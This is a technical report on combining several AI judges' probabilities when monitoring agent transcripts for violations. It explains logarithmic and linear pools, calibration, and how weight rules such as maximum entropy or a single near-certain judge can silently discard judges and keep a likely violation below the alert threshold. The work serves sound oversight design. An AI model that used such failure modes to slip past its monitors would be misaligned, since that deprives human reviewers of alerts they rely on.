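# Logarithmic pooling of several AI judges' probabilities, and whether rules for choosing the weights discard some judges

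## Combining several judges' probabilities into one verdict

An AI judge is a language model prompted to assess a piece of work, usually another AI system's, and return a score, a verdict or a probability. Judges were first used as a cheap replacement for people grading chatbot answers. They now also read transcripts, which are records of what an AI agent did during a task. In *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026), the judge receives the user's request and the agent's full transcript. It is prompted to assess separately whether the agent stayed within its permitted scope and whether it did anything unsafe, and then to give one score. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), OpenAI uses a GPT-5.4 Thinking model to review its own coding agents' sessions after they end and send suspicious cases to human reviewers.

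### From one judge to a panel

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes three well-documented biases of single judges: favouring an answer because of its position, favouring longer answers, and favouring answers from the judge's own model family. The family bias is the most direct argument for a panel, since judges from different companies would favour different families.

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, made an early case for using a panel of models instead of a single judge. They compared a panel of three small models of the time (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) with GPT-4 judging alone. On one set of factual questions, the panel's agreement with human graders was 0.763 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, against 0.627 for GPT-4. The panel also cost seven to eight times less. Part of the gap came from the prompt,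 since telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa to 0.725, and on another dataset Haiku alone slightly beat the full panel. The idea spread anyway. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, in *RoPoLL*, describe juries of models as a practical alternative to a single judge, though they also show that one corrupted judge can bias the standard pooled score without limit. Large panels also provide less independent information than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges carried about as much information as two with independent errors, and Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, got roughly the same figure for thirty-two.

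Verga and colleagues combined their judges by majority vote when the possible verdicts were right and wrong, and by averaging when the verdict was a score from 1 to 5. A vote discards the judges' confidence, so three judges who each think a violation 55% likely produce the same unanimous verdict as three who each think it 99% likely. Someone deciding whether to wake a colleague needs to know the difference. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, argues that evaluation systems increasingly have to report how confident one should be, as well as which answer won.

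### Where a judge's probability comes from

There are three usual ways to get a probability out of a language model, and they can give different numbers for the same case.

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the prompt demands a bare "yes" or "no", an engineer can read the two probabilities directly. If "yes" has 0.76 and "no" has 0.04, with the rest spread over irrelevant tokens, dividing 0.76 by their sum of 0.80 gives "yes" a probability of 0.95. This also works for a scale. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) takes the probability of each allowed score, rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one, and keeps the whole distribution. Keeping only the most likely score would hide the difference between two judges who both favor 4 when one of them also puts a good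 deal of probability on 3 and 5. In practice, this method often can't be used because most deployed models do not expose their token probabilities (*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, 2026).

The simpler way to get a probability from a judge is to ask for one. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, told each judge to reply with one number between 0 and 1, took the first number in the reply, and entered 0.5 if the reply was unusable. They also moved exact zeros and ones inward by a millionth, a sensible precaution before taking logarithms. The replies tend to cluster around certain values. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which stated confidence mostly fell between 80 and 100%, and mostly on multiples of five.

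Finally, one can ask the model the same question many times and count the answers. If 16 of 20 runs return "violation", the probability is 0.80. This works on any model, but *CLSGen* (2026) notes that it takes a lot of computation. The estimate is also coarse, since 20 runs cannot produce 0.97 and give a probability of exactly 1 if they all return "violation".

These numbers can be treated as probabilities only if they are calibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) uses the standard definition, under which a model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the transcripts to which a judge gives 0.80 should therefore contain a violation. Calibration is a property of the numbers as a group, and it does not make a judge useful. For example, a judge that gave 0.7 to every transcript would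 be calibrated if 70% of them contained a violation.

The most direct recent test on judges, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), compared ways of getting a judge's probabilities on 490 pairs of chatbot answers. Landesberg sorted the judge's probabilities that answer A was better into five bands and compared each band's average with how often A really was better. Probabilities that the judge stated on request missed by 0.12 on average. Token probabilities missed by 0.27 and clustered near 0 and 1. In the top band, the average token probability was 0.98, but A was better only 61% of the time. Landesberg attributes this to token probabilities measuring how firmly the model has settled on its output once it has to write "A" or "B", rather than how strong its evidence is. The stated probabilities were also far off in one band, where they averaged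 0.69 but A was better only 46% of the time.

Those figures are rough because they come from only 490 pairs split into five bands, and they do not hold everywhere. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* cites earlier studies in which token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice and yes/no questions. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, may explain part of the difference. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say it damages calibration even as accuracy improves. They also checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any, so someone assembling a panel can't just look them up.

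Models differ widely in how accurate their stated probabilities are. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 four-choice questions to fifteen models and asked for a probability with each answer. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% would score 0.1875 on average. The two best models scored 0.103, the worst scored 0.367, and five of the fifteen did worse than random guessing at 25%. The questions were general, and the models are not the newest. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (2026), which is closer to oversight work, tested a judge of compliance with regulatory principles and found calibration errors of 0.22 to 0.27 before any correction.

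### Three judges and an alert at 0.75

Suppose three judges, A, B and C, each read the transcript of an agent's work and give a probability that it shows a serious violation. The system alerts a human if the combined probability is at least 0.75.

| Judge | Probability p | Odds p/(1−p) | Log-odds ln(p/(1−p)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 19 | 2.944 |
| B | 0.80 | 4 | 1.386 |
| C | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.405 |

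Odds are the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it isn't, which for A gives nineteen to one. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at a probability of 0.5, positive above it and negative below it. They have no upper or lower limit, and a probability of exactly 1 causes trouble because its log-odds are infinite. The same change in probability changes the log-odds more near 0 or 1 than near 0.5. Going from 0.60 to 0.80 adds about 0.98 to the log-odds, while the smaller step from 0.80 to 0.95 adds about 1.56.

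The obvious way to combine the three probabilities is the linear pool, which is their weighted average. The weights set how much each judge counts. They are never negative, and they sum to one. If each judge has a weight of one third, the linear pool gives (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.60)/3 = 0.783, and the human gets an alert. If C has half the weight and A and B have a quarter each, the result is 0.738 and the human gets no alert, although the judges' probabilities are unchanged.

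The logarithmic pool instead takes a weighted geometric mean, with each judge's weight as an exponent on its distribution. For a yes/no question, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) writes this as a weighted sum of log-odds, turned back into a probability. Liu and colleagues use a version of this pool to combine the score distributions of six small models acting as judges. Because the pool works in log-odds, bad calibration distorts the result more than the raw probabilities suggest. Landesberg's token probability of 0.98 has log-odds of 3.89, almost nine times the 0.45 that corresponds to the 61% he observed, so a judge like that has far more influence on the sum than its record supports.

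A judge can have substantial weight and still barely affect the result. In the equal-weight average, B has a third of the weight, but removing it and giving A and C half each only moves the result from 0.783 to 0.775, because B's probability is close to the average of the other two. Removing C instead raises the average to 0.875, and removing A lowers it to 0.70, which is below the line. A judge counts as discarded here if removing it and rescaling the other weights to sum to one leaves the pooled result unchanged or nearly so. A judge with zero weight always meets this definition, but on a single transcript a judge with nonzero weight can meet it too, as B does.

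The effective number of weighted judges, defined as one divided by the sum of the squared weights, summarizes the weights. It is 3 for three equal weights, 2.67 for weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and 1 when one judge has all the weight.

### Choosing weights without labelled cases

Most people would set the weights by track record, giving more weight to judges that have been right more often. This requires labelled cases, which are transcripts where a human has already determined whether there was a violation. Serious violations are hopefully rare, and an expert may have to read a long transcript to label a single case.

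Labels from an old task are not a safe substitute for labels from the new one. Afrin and Shihab fitted corrections to judges' probabilities on one kind of task and applied them to another. The harm rate, their measure of how often a correction backfires, was 0.34 for a standard correction fitted on the old task and 0.09 for a simpler one fitted on sixteen labelled cases from the new task. Most of their judges were small open models, so the exact rates may not hold for stronger ones. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates can depend on the transcripts it reads, so rates measured on one agent cannot in general be applied to another. A team that has just deployed a new agent may have no labelled cases from it.

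Equal weights need no labels, but they treat every judge as equally reliable, and Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Who can we trust?* that judges vary substantially across tasks. Picking the weights by hand lets somebody's opinion of the models, or of the companies that make them, influence the alert. This matters for the logarithmic pool because its result depends heavily on the weights, according to Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2023) in *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling*.

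Objectively chosen weights are therefore appealing, because they follow from a stated rule and not from anyone's opinion of the judges. The term comes from the literature on human experts. *Choosing the weights for the logarithmic pooling of probability distributions* (De Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2015), an early version of the same work, describes three approaches as "objective", each of which relies on standard probability theory.

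One rule is to pick the weights that give the pooled distribution the most spread, because someone who knows almost nothing about the judges' reliability should not reach a confident answer. Entropy measures the spread. For a yes/no question with probability p, it equals −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p), which peaks at 0.693 when p is 0.5. Judge A's probability of 0.95 has an entropy of 0.199, and judge C's 0.60 has an entropy of 0.673.

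Another approach looks for the pool with the smallest total Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the judges' own distributions. KL(f||g) is the expected loss from using the distribution g when f is true, where a forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Using C's probability when A is right gives a loss of 0.333, while using A's when C is right gives 0.556. The divergence therefore depends on the order of the two distributions, and overconfidence leads to the larger loss.

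The third approach starts from a probability distribution over all possible sets of weights and updates it on data, rather than settling on one set. It can therefore begin without labels, but it learns only as evidence arrives. The usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter per judge. Under Dirichlet(1,1,1), every way of splitting the weight among three judges is equally plausible; under Dirichlet(2,1,1), the first judge's weight averages 0.5. The Beta distribution is the equivalent for a single unknown proportion, and its mean is its first parameter divided by the sum of the two. Li uses it for a judge's accuracy. A judge that got 7 of 8 test cases right has the distribution Beta(8,2), with a mean of 0.80. One that got 79 of 98 right has Beta(80,20), with the same mean and about a third of the spread. De Carvalho and colleagues use Beta distributions for the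 opinions themselves, when experts estimate a proportion such as a survival rate.

None of these rules takes into account who the judges are. But the entropy and divergence rules do use the judges' probabilities, so those probabilities alone can determine which judges receive any weight. In an example with four experts, de Carvalho and colleagues found that the results ranged from discarding some opinions to weighting them all equally, depending on the method.

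A human expert whose opinion had zero weight would probably find out and object. The same treatment of an AI judge is harder to notice, because the company still pays for three models, the log still lists three probabilities, and the reviewer sees one combined figure. People do drop judges on purpose, and Li describes keeping only the most accurate ones as the prevailing habit, but then somebody made the choice and can explain it. A weight rule that looks neutral could drop judges as a side effect of its formula, and might leave one judge deciding alone without anyone noticing. Which judge was left would matter for the transcript above, because A or B alone would trigger the alert and C alone, at 0.60, would not.

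## How the logarithmic pool works

For n judges with distributions p₁ to pₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the logarithmic pool gives an outcome x the probability

pool(x) = c · p₁(x)^w₁ · p₂(x)^w₂ · … · pₙ(x)^wₙ

The normalising constant c makes the pooled probabilities sum to one, so it equals one divided by the sum of these products over all possible outcomes. This sum is short for a yes/no question or a score from 1 to 5. For a continuous quantity, such as a survival rate, an integral replaces the sum, which Carvalho and colleagues warn can be hard to compute.

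The three judges from before gave probabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and each has a weight of one third. The product for "violation" is (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.60)^(1/3) = 0.7697, and the product for "no violation" is (0.05 × 0.20 × 0.40)^(1/3) = 0.1587. Dividing 0.7697 by the sum of the two products, 0.9284, gives a pooled probability of 0.829.

Log-odds make this easier. Dividing the product for "yes" by the product for "no" cancels the constant and leaves the judges' odds, each raised to its weight. Taking logarithms turns that into a weighted sum:

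pooled log-odds = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ

Here L₁ to Lₙ are the judges' log-odds. The panel's log-odds of 2.944, 1.386 and 0.405 average 1.579, which again corresponds to a probability of 0.829. This is higher than the linear pool's 0.783 because A's 0.95 lies much further out on the log-odds scale than on the probability scale.

Some systems use this pool without calling it that. The last step of most language models, the softmax, turns raw scores called logits into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. Lee, Kondor and Ngo point out that adding models' logits is therefore the same as logarithmic pooling (*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, 2026). For example, averaging three judges' logits for "yes" and "no" produces a logarithmic pool with equal weights.

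### New evidence, before or after pooling

Suppose a reviewer then finds an email in which the user may have authorised what the agent did. Such an email is four times as likely if there was no violation as if there was one, so Bayes' rule divides the odds of a violation by four. The reviewer can apply this update to the pooled probability, or apply it to each judge's probability and pool again.

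The logarithmic pool gives the same result whether the reviewer pools or updates first. Updating the pooled odds of 4.85 gives odds of 1.21, or a probability of 0.548. Updating the judges first changes their probabilities to 0.826, 0.500 and 0.273, which also pool to 0.548. The linear pool gives 0.475 if the reviewer pools first and 0.533 if the reviewer updates first, so whether a violation appears more likely than not depends on the order.

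Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, credit Madansky with naming this property external Bayesianity. The logarithmic pool has it when the weights sum to one. New evidence multiplies every judge's probability for x by the same factor, ℓ(x), before rescaling. The pool raises each judge's factor to that judge's weight and multiplies the results, which gives ℓ(x)^(w₁ + … + wₙ). The rescaling constants do not depend on x, so they are absorbed into c. If the weights sum to one, the combined factor is ℓ(x), the same as if the pool itself had been updated. If they summed to two, it would be ℓ(x)², and the pool would count the email twice.

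Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that, under certain regularity conditions, the logarithmic pool with non-negative weights summing to one is the only externally Bayesian rule. The 1986 paper then characterised all externally Bayesian rules. For continuous quantities, Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, give one version of the extra condition, which is that the pooled value at a point may depend only on the judges' values at that point, apart from rescaling.

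The conditions matter for AI judges because many oversight questions are yes/no questions, and for those the median of three judges' probabilities is externally Bayesian, as the logarithmic pool is. The email lowers every judge's log-odds by 1.386, so it lowers the median log-odds by the same amount. Someone who wants this property and distrusts extreme judges could use the median instead.

External Bayesianity saves work. When the email turns up, dividing the pooled odds by four replaces three new model runs, and a correction to the assumed base rate of violations works the same way. This shortcut assumes that every judge would treat the email as equally strong evidence. A language model that rereads the transcript with the email attached may not divide its odds by anything close to four.

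The guarantee also assumes that the weights stay fixed. Koliander and colleagues stress that choosing weights from the judges' own distributions departs from the framework in which these theorems hold. The maximum-entropy and minimum-KL rules both choose weights that way, so the email might change the weights as well as the probabilities, and the guarantee does not automatically apply.

### Properties that need more than two outcomes

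The second property, relative propensity consistency, concerns the ratio of the probabilities each judge gives to two outcomes, a and b. If no judge's ratio falls from one case to another, the pooled ratio must not fall either. The logarithmic pool satisfies this because its ratio is the product of the judges' ratios, each raised to the power of that judge's weight. Carvalho and colleagues cite a proof by Genest and co-authors, also from 1984, that it is the only pool that does so when there are at least three outcomes.

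Here are two equally weighted judges, D and E, on two transcripts:

| | Serious violation | Minor violation | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| First transcript: judge D | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| First transcript: judge E | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Linear pool | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.414 |
| Second transcript: judge D | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| Second transcript: judge E | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
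| Linear pool | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.169 | 0.169 | 0.662 |

On both transcripts, judge D rates a serious violation three times as probable as a minor one, and judge E does the reverse. The logarithmic pool gives the two equal probability each time. The linear pool makes "serious" more probable on the first transcript and "minor" much more probable on the second, although neither judge's ratio has changed. This happens because a judge that gives most of its probability to "none" adds little to the averages for "serious" and "minor".

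This matters if the severity of a violation becomes a separate question later. Suppose a human confirms that the second transcript contains a violation, ruling out "none". *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) notes that ruling out options and rescaling the rest doesn't change the ratios between the remaining options in a logarithmic pool. Here, "serious" gets 0.50 whether one rescales before or after pooling. The linear pool gives 0.30 if one pools first and 0.50 if one rescales first. On a yes/no question, however, relative propensity consistency requires only that the pooled probability not fall when no judge's probability falls, and the linear pool also meets that requirement.

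The linear pool, unlike the logarithmic pool, satisfies marginalisation, which means that merging categories before or after pooling gives the same result. For the probability that the first transcript contains any violation, the linear pool gives 0.60 either way. The logarithmic pool gives 0.586 if the three categories are pooled before "serious" is added to "minor", and 0.620 if the two are added for each judge first. A team that pools scores and then applies a cut-off can therefore get a different alert from a team that applies the cut-off first.

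For continuous quantities, Koliander and colleagues prove that any rule with both marginalisation and external Bayesianity must copy one fixed judge and ignore the rest. They also observe that this useless rule satisfies ten of the twelve axioms they consider, which is a good reason not to choose a pool by counting axioms.

The third property is log-concavity. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its probabilities never curves upward, which implies a single peak and tails that drop off quickly. A weighted sum of such curves doesn't curve upward either, so the logarithmic pool of log-concave distributions is log-concave. Carvalho and colleagues prove that no other pool guarantees this.

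The guarantee of a single peak isn't always desirable for a panel of judges. Suppose one judge gives the scores 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, and another gives the same numbers in reverse. With equal weights, the linear pool has peaks of 0.255 at both ends. The logarithmic pool has one peak of 0.294 at a score of 3, although each judge gave that score only 0.15. Allard, Comunian and Renard (2012), in *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience*, consider several peaks undesirable because their sources all carry partial information about the same piece of ground. In oversight, a reviewer may need to see both peaks, because they show that one judge found something and the other didn't. For a yes/no question, the guarantee adds nothing, because every distribution over two outcomes is log-concave.

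### Which pool is closest to the judges

A pool can also be justified as the single distribution closest overall to the judges' distributions. *A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools* (Abbas, 2009) shows that the closest distribution depends on the direction of the KL divergence. With the weights fixed, the logarithmic pool minimises the weighted sum of KL(pool||judge), and the linear pool minimises the weighted sum of KL(judge||pool).

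The first result follows from an identity that *Information from coincidences* (2026) states in general form. Let q be any candidate distribution, and let Z be the total of the weighted products, so that c = 1/Z. Writing out the divergences and collecting terms gives

w₁KL(q||p₁) + … + wₙKL(q||pₙ) = KL(q||pool) − ln Z

The last term does not depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so the total is smallest when q is the logarithmic pool, where it equals −ln Z. For the three judges, that is −ln 0.9284 = 0.074. Using the linear pool's 0.783 instead raises the total to 0.081.

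The argument for the linear pool is similar. Let "average" be the weighted average of the judges' distributions. The weighted sum of KL(judge||q) equals KL(average||q) plus a constant, so the sum is smallest when q is the average.

KL(judge||pool) becomes very large if the pool gives almost no probability to something the judge considers possible, so the linear pool keeps some probability on everything that any judge considers possible. KL(pool||judge) becomes very large if the pool gives substantial probability to something a judge considers nearly impossible, so the logarithmic pool avoids doing that. Neither result determines how to choose the weights. Minimum-KL weights come from a second optimisation, which varies the weights while keeping the pool logarithmic.

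Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, link the choice of pool to the rule used to score forecasts. The logarithmic pool goes with the log score, and the linear pool goes with the quadratic score, a form of the Brier score. Each pool maximises the guaranteed improvement in its score over picking one judge at random, with probabilities equal to the weights. Under the log score, the logarithmic pool beats a random pick from the three judges by 0.074 whether or not there was a violation. The linear pool beats it by 0.311 if there was no violation but by only 0.018 if there was one.

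A team can therefore choose between the two pools by deciding whether differences between small probabilities matter. The log score treats 0.01 and 0.001 as very different forecasts, while the quadratic score treats them as nearly the same. Serious violations are rare, so a monitoring team may well care about that difference. If it does, and the judges' small probabilities are meaningful, the logarithmic pool is the natural choice. How the two pools perform on real AI models is an empirical question, which this report covers in its discussion of weights learned from past verdicts.

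### One judge that is nearly certain

If one judge with positive weight gives a violation a probability of zero, the product for "violation" is zero, because zero raised to any positive power is zero. The pooled probability is then also zero, however small that judge's weight is. Koliander and colleagues call this the veto property. Similarly, if a judge with positive weight gives a probability of one, the product for "no violation" is zero and the pooled probability is one, unless another such judge gives zero. In that case both products are zero and the pool is undefined, which Allard and colleagues call a deadlock.

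Because of the veto, a judge can have a large weight and still not affect the pooled probability. Suppose two judges give 0.95, a third gives zero, and each has a weight of one third. The effective number of weighted judges is 3, but removing either or both of the judges at 0.95 leaves the pooled probability at zero. Both therefore count as discarded, even though no weight rule dropped them.

Smaller probabilities produce a milder version. The table shows what happens to the same panel as the third judge becomes more certain:

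| Third judge | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.727 | 0.650 |
| 0.01 | 0.606 | 0.637 |
| 0.0001 | 0.248 | 0.633 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.633 |

A probability of 0.0001 gives the third judge log-odds of −9.21, while the other two judges have 2.94 each. With weights of one third, the third judge lowers the sum by 3.07, and the other two together raise it by only 1.96. Judges with equal weights can therefore have unequal influence, because a judge's influence on the sum is its weight times its log-odds, and log-odds have no limit.

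Whether that is good depends on why the third judge's probability is so low. If the judge found a clear authorisation that the others missed, 0.0001 is informative, and the linear pool loses most of that information by treating it almost like 0.05. If the judge is merely overconfident, it overrides the other two for no good reason. Landesberg's results for token probabilities suggest that overconfidence is the bigger concern with AI judges. In this example, overconfidence is dangerous because it makes a probable violation look unlikely.

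The usual remedy is to keep probabilities away from 0 and 1. Allard and colleagues suggest the interval from 0.001 to 0.999, while Afrin and Shihab moved exact zeros by only a millionth. This choice strongly affects the result. With two judges at 0.95 and one at zero, the first limit gives a pooled probability of 0.416 and the second gives 0.066. Anyone who uses this pool should therefore choose the limit deliberately and record it. Setting it at 0.001 assumes that no judge is reliable enough for its confidence to count beyond odds of about a thousand to one.

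Other pools fall between the linear and logarithmic pools. They raise the judges' probabilities to a power α, average them, undo the power and rescale. Setting α to 1 gives the linear pool, and letting α approach 0 gives the logarithmic pool. Koliander and colleagues note that any positive α removes the veto, and that a risk-averse user may prefer a larger value.

### Weights that sum to more than one

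So far the weights have summed to one, which makes the pooled log-odds an average. If all three judges give 0.80, the pooled probability is also 0.80. Allard and colleagues argue that this is right only in some cases. If the judges all relied on the same suspicious command, their agreement adds no evidence, and 0.80 is correct. If each relied on something different, the combined evidence for a violation is stronger than any one judge's, so the pooled probability should be above 0.80.

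Bayes' rule gives the exact answer when the judges' evidence is conditionally independent. This means that once one knows whether there was a violation, one judge's evidence tells nothing further about another's. Each judge starts from the same prior odds and multiplies them by the strength of its own evidence. To combine the judges, one multiplies the prior odds by all of these strengths, which gives

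combined log-odds = L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ − (n − 1)L₀

where L₀ is the log-odds of the prior. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, derived a product formula of this kind, and Koliander and colleagues prove the version for continuous quantities. If a violation and no violation are equally likely beforehand, L₀ is zero and every judge simply has a weight of one. The three judges' odds of 19, 4 and 1.5 then multiply to 114, a probability of 0.991. The average gave 0.829.

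Allard and colleagues show that maximising entropy under certain constraints leads to the logarithmic pool's formula. This differs from using maximum entropy to choose the weights, which produces weights that sum to one and can give a judge zero weight.

The prior can make a large difference. If only one transcript in a hundred contains a violation, and the judges' probabilities already take that into account, the formula puts the odds of a violation at more than a million to one. Even C's 0.60 would then be strong evidence, because it would have moved the probability up from 0.01. But a language model's answer does not include the base rate it used, if it used one. If the weights sum to one, the prior cancels out, which is an advantage when nobody knows what it is.

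Extremising lies between averaging and adding log-odds. It multiplies the average log-odds by a factor greater than one, which pushes the pooled probability away from 0.5. With n equally weighted judges and a factor a, each judge's weight is a/n and the weights sum to a. Extremising is meant to correct for the fact that forecasters who hedge, or who each hold only part of the evidence, tend to be too cautious individually. According to a forum post, *Aggregating forecasts*, Satopää and co-authors estimated that the best factor for their forecasting data lay between 1.161 and 3.921. For the three judges, factors in that range give pooled probabilities from 0.862 to 0.998. The factor is fitted to a particular dataset, so it can't be assumed to suit AI judges without labelled cases to check it on.

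The objection to extremising is that AI judges share most of their evidence. They usually read the same transcript, and models trained on similar text may misread it in similar ways. Giving each of three judges a weight of one would count a single suspicious command three times. Dietrich and List argue in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that the choice between geometric pooling, which is the logarithmic pool, and multiplying the opinions together depends on whether the opinions rest on shared or private information. By that test, a panel reading one transcript should use weights that sum to about one. A larger sum is easier to justify when one judge reads the transcript, another the code changes and a third the network log.

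Overconfident judges are a reason to make the weights sum to less than one, which pulls the pooled probability back towards 0.5. With equal weights, the three judges' pooled probability stays above the alert line of 0.75 only if the weights sum to at least 0.70. Kohli's estimate of two effective votes among nine judges would, very roughly, justify a sum as high as two, whereas full independence would allow a sum of nine.

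## Maximum-entropy weights and the judge who is least sure

When the weights sum to one, the logarithmic pool is a compromise between the judges, and the weights set how much influence each judge has. The maximum-entropy rule chooses the weights that give the pooled distribution the highest entropy. It uses only the judges' distributions, so a team can apply it to a new agent before labelling any cases.

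When judges A, B and C give probabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, the rule gives C all the weight. The panel returns 0.60 and the human gets no alert, although A or B alone would have triggered one.

### Where the rule comes from

The reason Carvalho and colleagues give for the rule is that someone with almost no idea which experts are reliable should claim no more than the experts' opinions require.

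*Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* traces the underlying principle to a 1957 paper by the physicist Edwin Jaynes. In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) starts from the requirement that two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. One of his examples is an impurity atom that can sit at any of n places in a crystal. Experiments have shown that a certain cosine that depends on the atom's position has an average of 0.3, and many distributions over the n places have that average. The maximum-entropy distribution is the most spread-out of these and adds no information beyond the measured average.

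When the rule chooses weights, the only candidates are the distributions that the pool can produce from the judges' opinions, and nobody has measured anything. Jaynes wanted a statistical analysis to make use "not of anybody's personal opinions" but of the factual data behind them. But he respected a competent engineer's judgment of a machine if it rested on calculations of stress and wear. By that standard, A's 0.95 should count to the extent that the transcript supports it, but the maximum-entropy rule has no access to the transcript.

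With no constraints, the maximum-entropy answer to any yes/no question is 0.5. Only the judges' opinions constrain the pooled probability, so the rule moves it as close to 0.5 as they allow.

Carvalho and colleagues also cite two precedents from the 1990s that use maximum entropy differently. Savchuk and Martz (1994), in *Bayes reliability estimation using multiple sources of prior information*, use it one step earlier, to turn each source's incomplete statement into a full distribution. They then combine the distributions in a mixture, which is a linear pool. *Maximum Entropy Aggregation of Expert Predictions* (Myung and colleagues, 1996) uses maximum entropy to combine experts, but it also measures each expert's competence, based on the distance between predictions and actual outcomes, and allows for dependence between the experts. Measuring competence requires a track record, which a team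 with a new agent lacks. The rule for choosing weights in a logarithmic pool therefore uses less information than the 1996 method.

### Four experts and a survival probability

The standard worked example comes from Savchuk and Martz, and Carvalho and colleagues reanalyse it. Four experts assess the probability that a unit survives, and each gives only a mean. The four means are 0.95, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.70. Savchuk and Martz turned each mean into a Beta distribution by maximising entropy.

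The table lists the published parameters and weights. The entropies come from applying the Beta entropy formula to those parameters and are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A continuous distribution can have negative entropy, and on the interval from 0 to 1 every distribution does except the flat one, whose entropy is zero.

| Expert's mean | Beta parameters | Entropy (nats) | Maximum-entropy weight | Marginal likelihood |
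|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 18.10, 0.955 | −1.99 | 0 | 0.237 |
| 0.80 | 3.44, 0.860 | −0.63 | 0 | 0.211 |
| 0.90 | 8.32, 0.924 | −1.31 | 0 | 0.256 |
| 0.70 | 1.98, 0.848 | −0.27 | 1 | 0.163 |

The logarithmic pool of Beta distributions is another Beta distribution, whose parameters are the weighted averages of the experts' parameters. Equal weights give Beta(7.96, 0.897), with a mean of 0.90 and a 95% interval from 0.64 to 1.00. Maximum entropy gives all the weight to the expert whose mean is 0.70, so the pool is that expert's distribution, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.99. The rule in *Log-Linear Pool to Combine Prior Distributions* (Rufo, Martín and Pérez, 2012) selects the same expert.

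Nine of ten units then survived a test. The last column shows the marginal likelihood, which is the probability each distribution gave to exactly nine survivors before the test. Equal weights give 0.254, and the maximum-entropy pool gives 0.163, which is the lowest of the four experts' values. A flat distribution would give 1/11, or 0.091, because it makes every count from zero to ten equally likely.

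Equal weights therefore predicted the result about 1.6 times as well. A single test of ten units is weak evidence, and a different unit might have favored the pessimist. Still, the rule selected the expert who did worst, and it uses no information that could have prevented this.

In this example the damage is temporary, because ten trials are enough to outweigh a vague prior. After the nine survivors, the maximum-entropy estimate rises from 0.70 to 0.86, while the equal-weight estimate stays at 0.90. A panel reading one transcript has no such trials before it must decide whether to raise an alert, so its pooled probability has to be good enough without further data.

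The experts never said how sure they were. Their spreads come from the way Savchuk and Martz built the distributions, and the entropies in the table rise steadily as the mean gets closer to 0.5. The expert with the mean of 0.70 has the widest distribution because that mean is the closest to 0.5, and may have been as sure as the others. If a fifth expert had known nothing about the unit and answered 0.5, the same construction would have produced the flat distribution, which has an entropy of zero and would have taken all the weight from the other four.

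### When one judge must take all the weight

The survival example does not show whether discarding a judge is a rare accident. The derivations below, which use only the definition of the pool and the entropy formulas, show that it is unavoidable for some common kinds of judgment.

For yes/no questions, entropy is highest at a probability of 0.5 and falls steadily on either side, so maximising it means bringing the pooled log-odds as close to zero as possible. The pooled log-odds are a weighted average of the judges' log-odds. If these are all positive, the average can't be lower than the smallest of them, and it reaches the smallest only when that judge has all the weight. For A, B and C, the smallest is C's 0.405. Giving a tenth of the weight to B would raise the pooled log-odds to 0.503 and lower the entropy. The same argument applies when all the judges are below 0.5. In both cases, the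 effective number of weighted judges is one unless two judges tie for nearest to 0.5.

If C gives 0.30 instead, its log-odds are −0.847, and the judges lie on both sides of zero. Some weightings now make the pooled log-odds exactly zero, which gives a pooled probability of 0.5. These include 0.223 on A and 0.777 on C, 0.379 on B and 0.621 on C, and any mixture of those two solutions. With equal weights, the same three judges produce 0.761 and an alert. The rule would still produce 0.5 if A gave 0.999, because it would put less weight on A.

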